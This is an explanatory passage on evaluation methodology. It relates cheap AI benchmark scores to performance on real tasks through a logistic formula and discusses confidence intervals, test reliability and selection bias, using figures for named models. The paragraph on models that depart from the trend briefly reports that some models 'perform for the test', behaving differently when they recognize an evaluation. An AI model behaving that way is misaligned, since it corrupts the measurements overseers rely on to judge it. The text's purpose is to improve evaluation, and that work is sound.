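logit(share of real tasks done well) = constant + slope × cheap score

Published figures give a rough example, with the Capabilities Index as the cheap score. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 169 on the index and about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, while Fable 5.2 had 174 and 41.3%. The slope is then about 0.19 in log-odds per index point, so Gemini 4 Argon, with 166 on the index, should complete about 13% of the projects. These three models can't test the formula, because two of them have the same index score and nearly the same result, and a line will always fit two points. Running Gemini as a fourth model would test it. The formula would be supported if Gemini completed 11% of the projects, but not if it completed 25%.

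Six models are too few to establish a correlation. If the measured correlation is 0.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.98. With 20 models, it runs from 0.55 to 0.92. The models should also have been released around the same time, so that general progress doesn't inflate the correlation.

A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the cheap test is invalid, because noise in either test lowers it:

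measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the cheap test × reliability of the realistic test)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models. If two tests have a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.6, their measured correlation would be 0.68. The evaluator can estimate the reliability of a small realistic test by splitting its tasks in half, comparing the results, and correcting for the shorter length of each half.

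Models that depart from the trend are often more informative than the correlation. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's index score implied that it would do about as well as Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's tasks, but it did not. When a model departs from the trend, the evaluator should first rule out chance and faults in the harness, then read the model's work to see what went wrong. If the model misreads its own experiments, for example, a few cheap items on interpreting flawed data may catch the same weakness in later models. A departure can also be a sign of training for the cheap test, especially if all the models from one developer fall below the trend line. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) warns that models "perform for the test", and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it than at work.

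If evaluators run the expensive test only on the models that score best on the cheap one, they could miss a model that the cheap test underrates. For example, an evaluator who took the top three models from the public GDPval would have left out Fable 5, which came first on Mercor's private version. Adding one or two models at random from further down the list costs comparatively little and makes the correlation between the two tests easier to estimate, because the scores cover a wider range.
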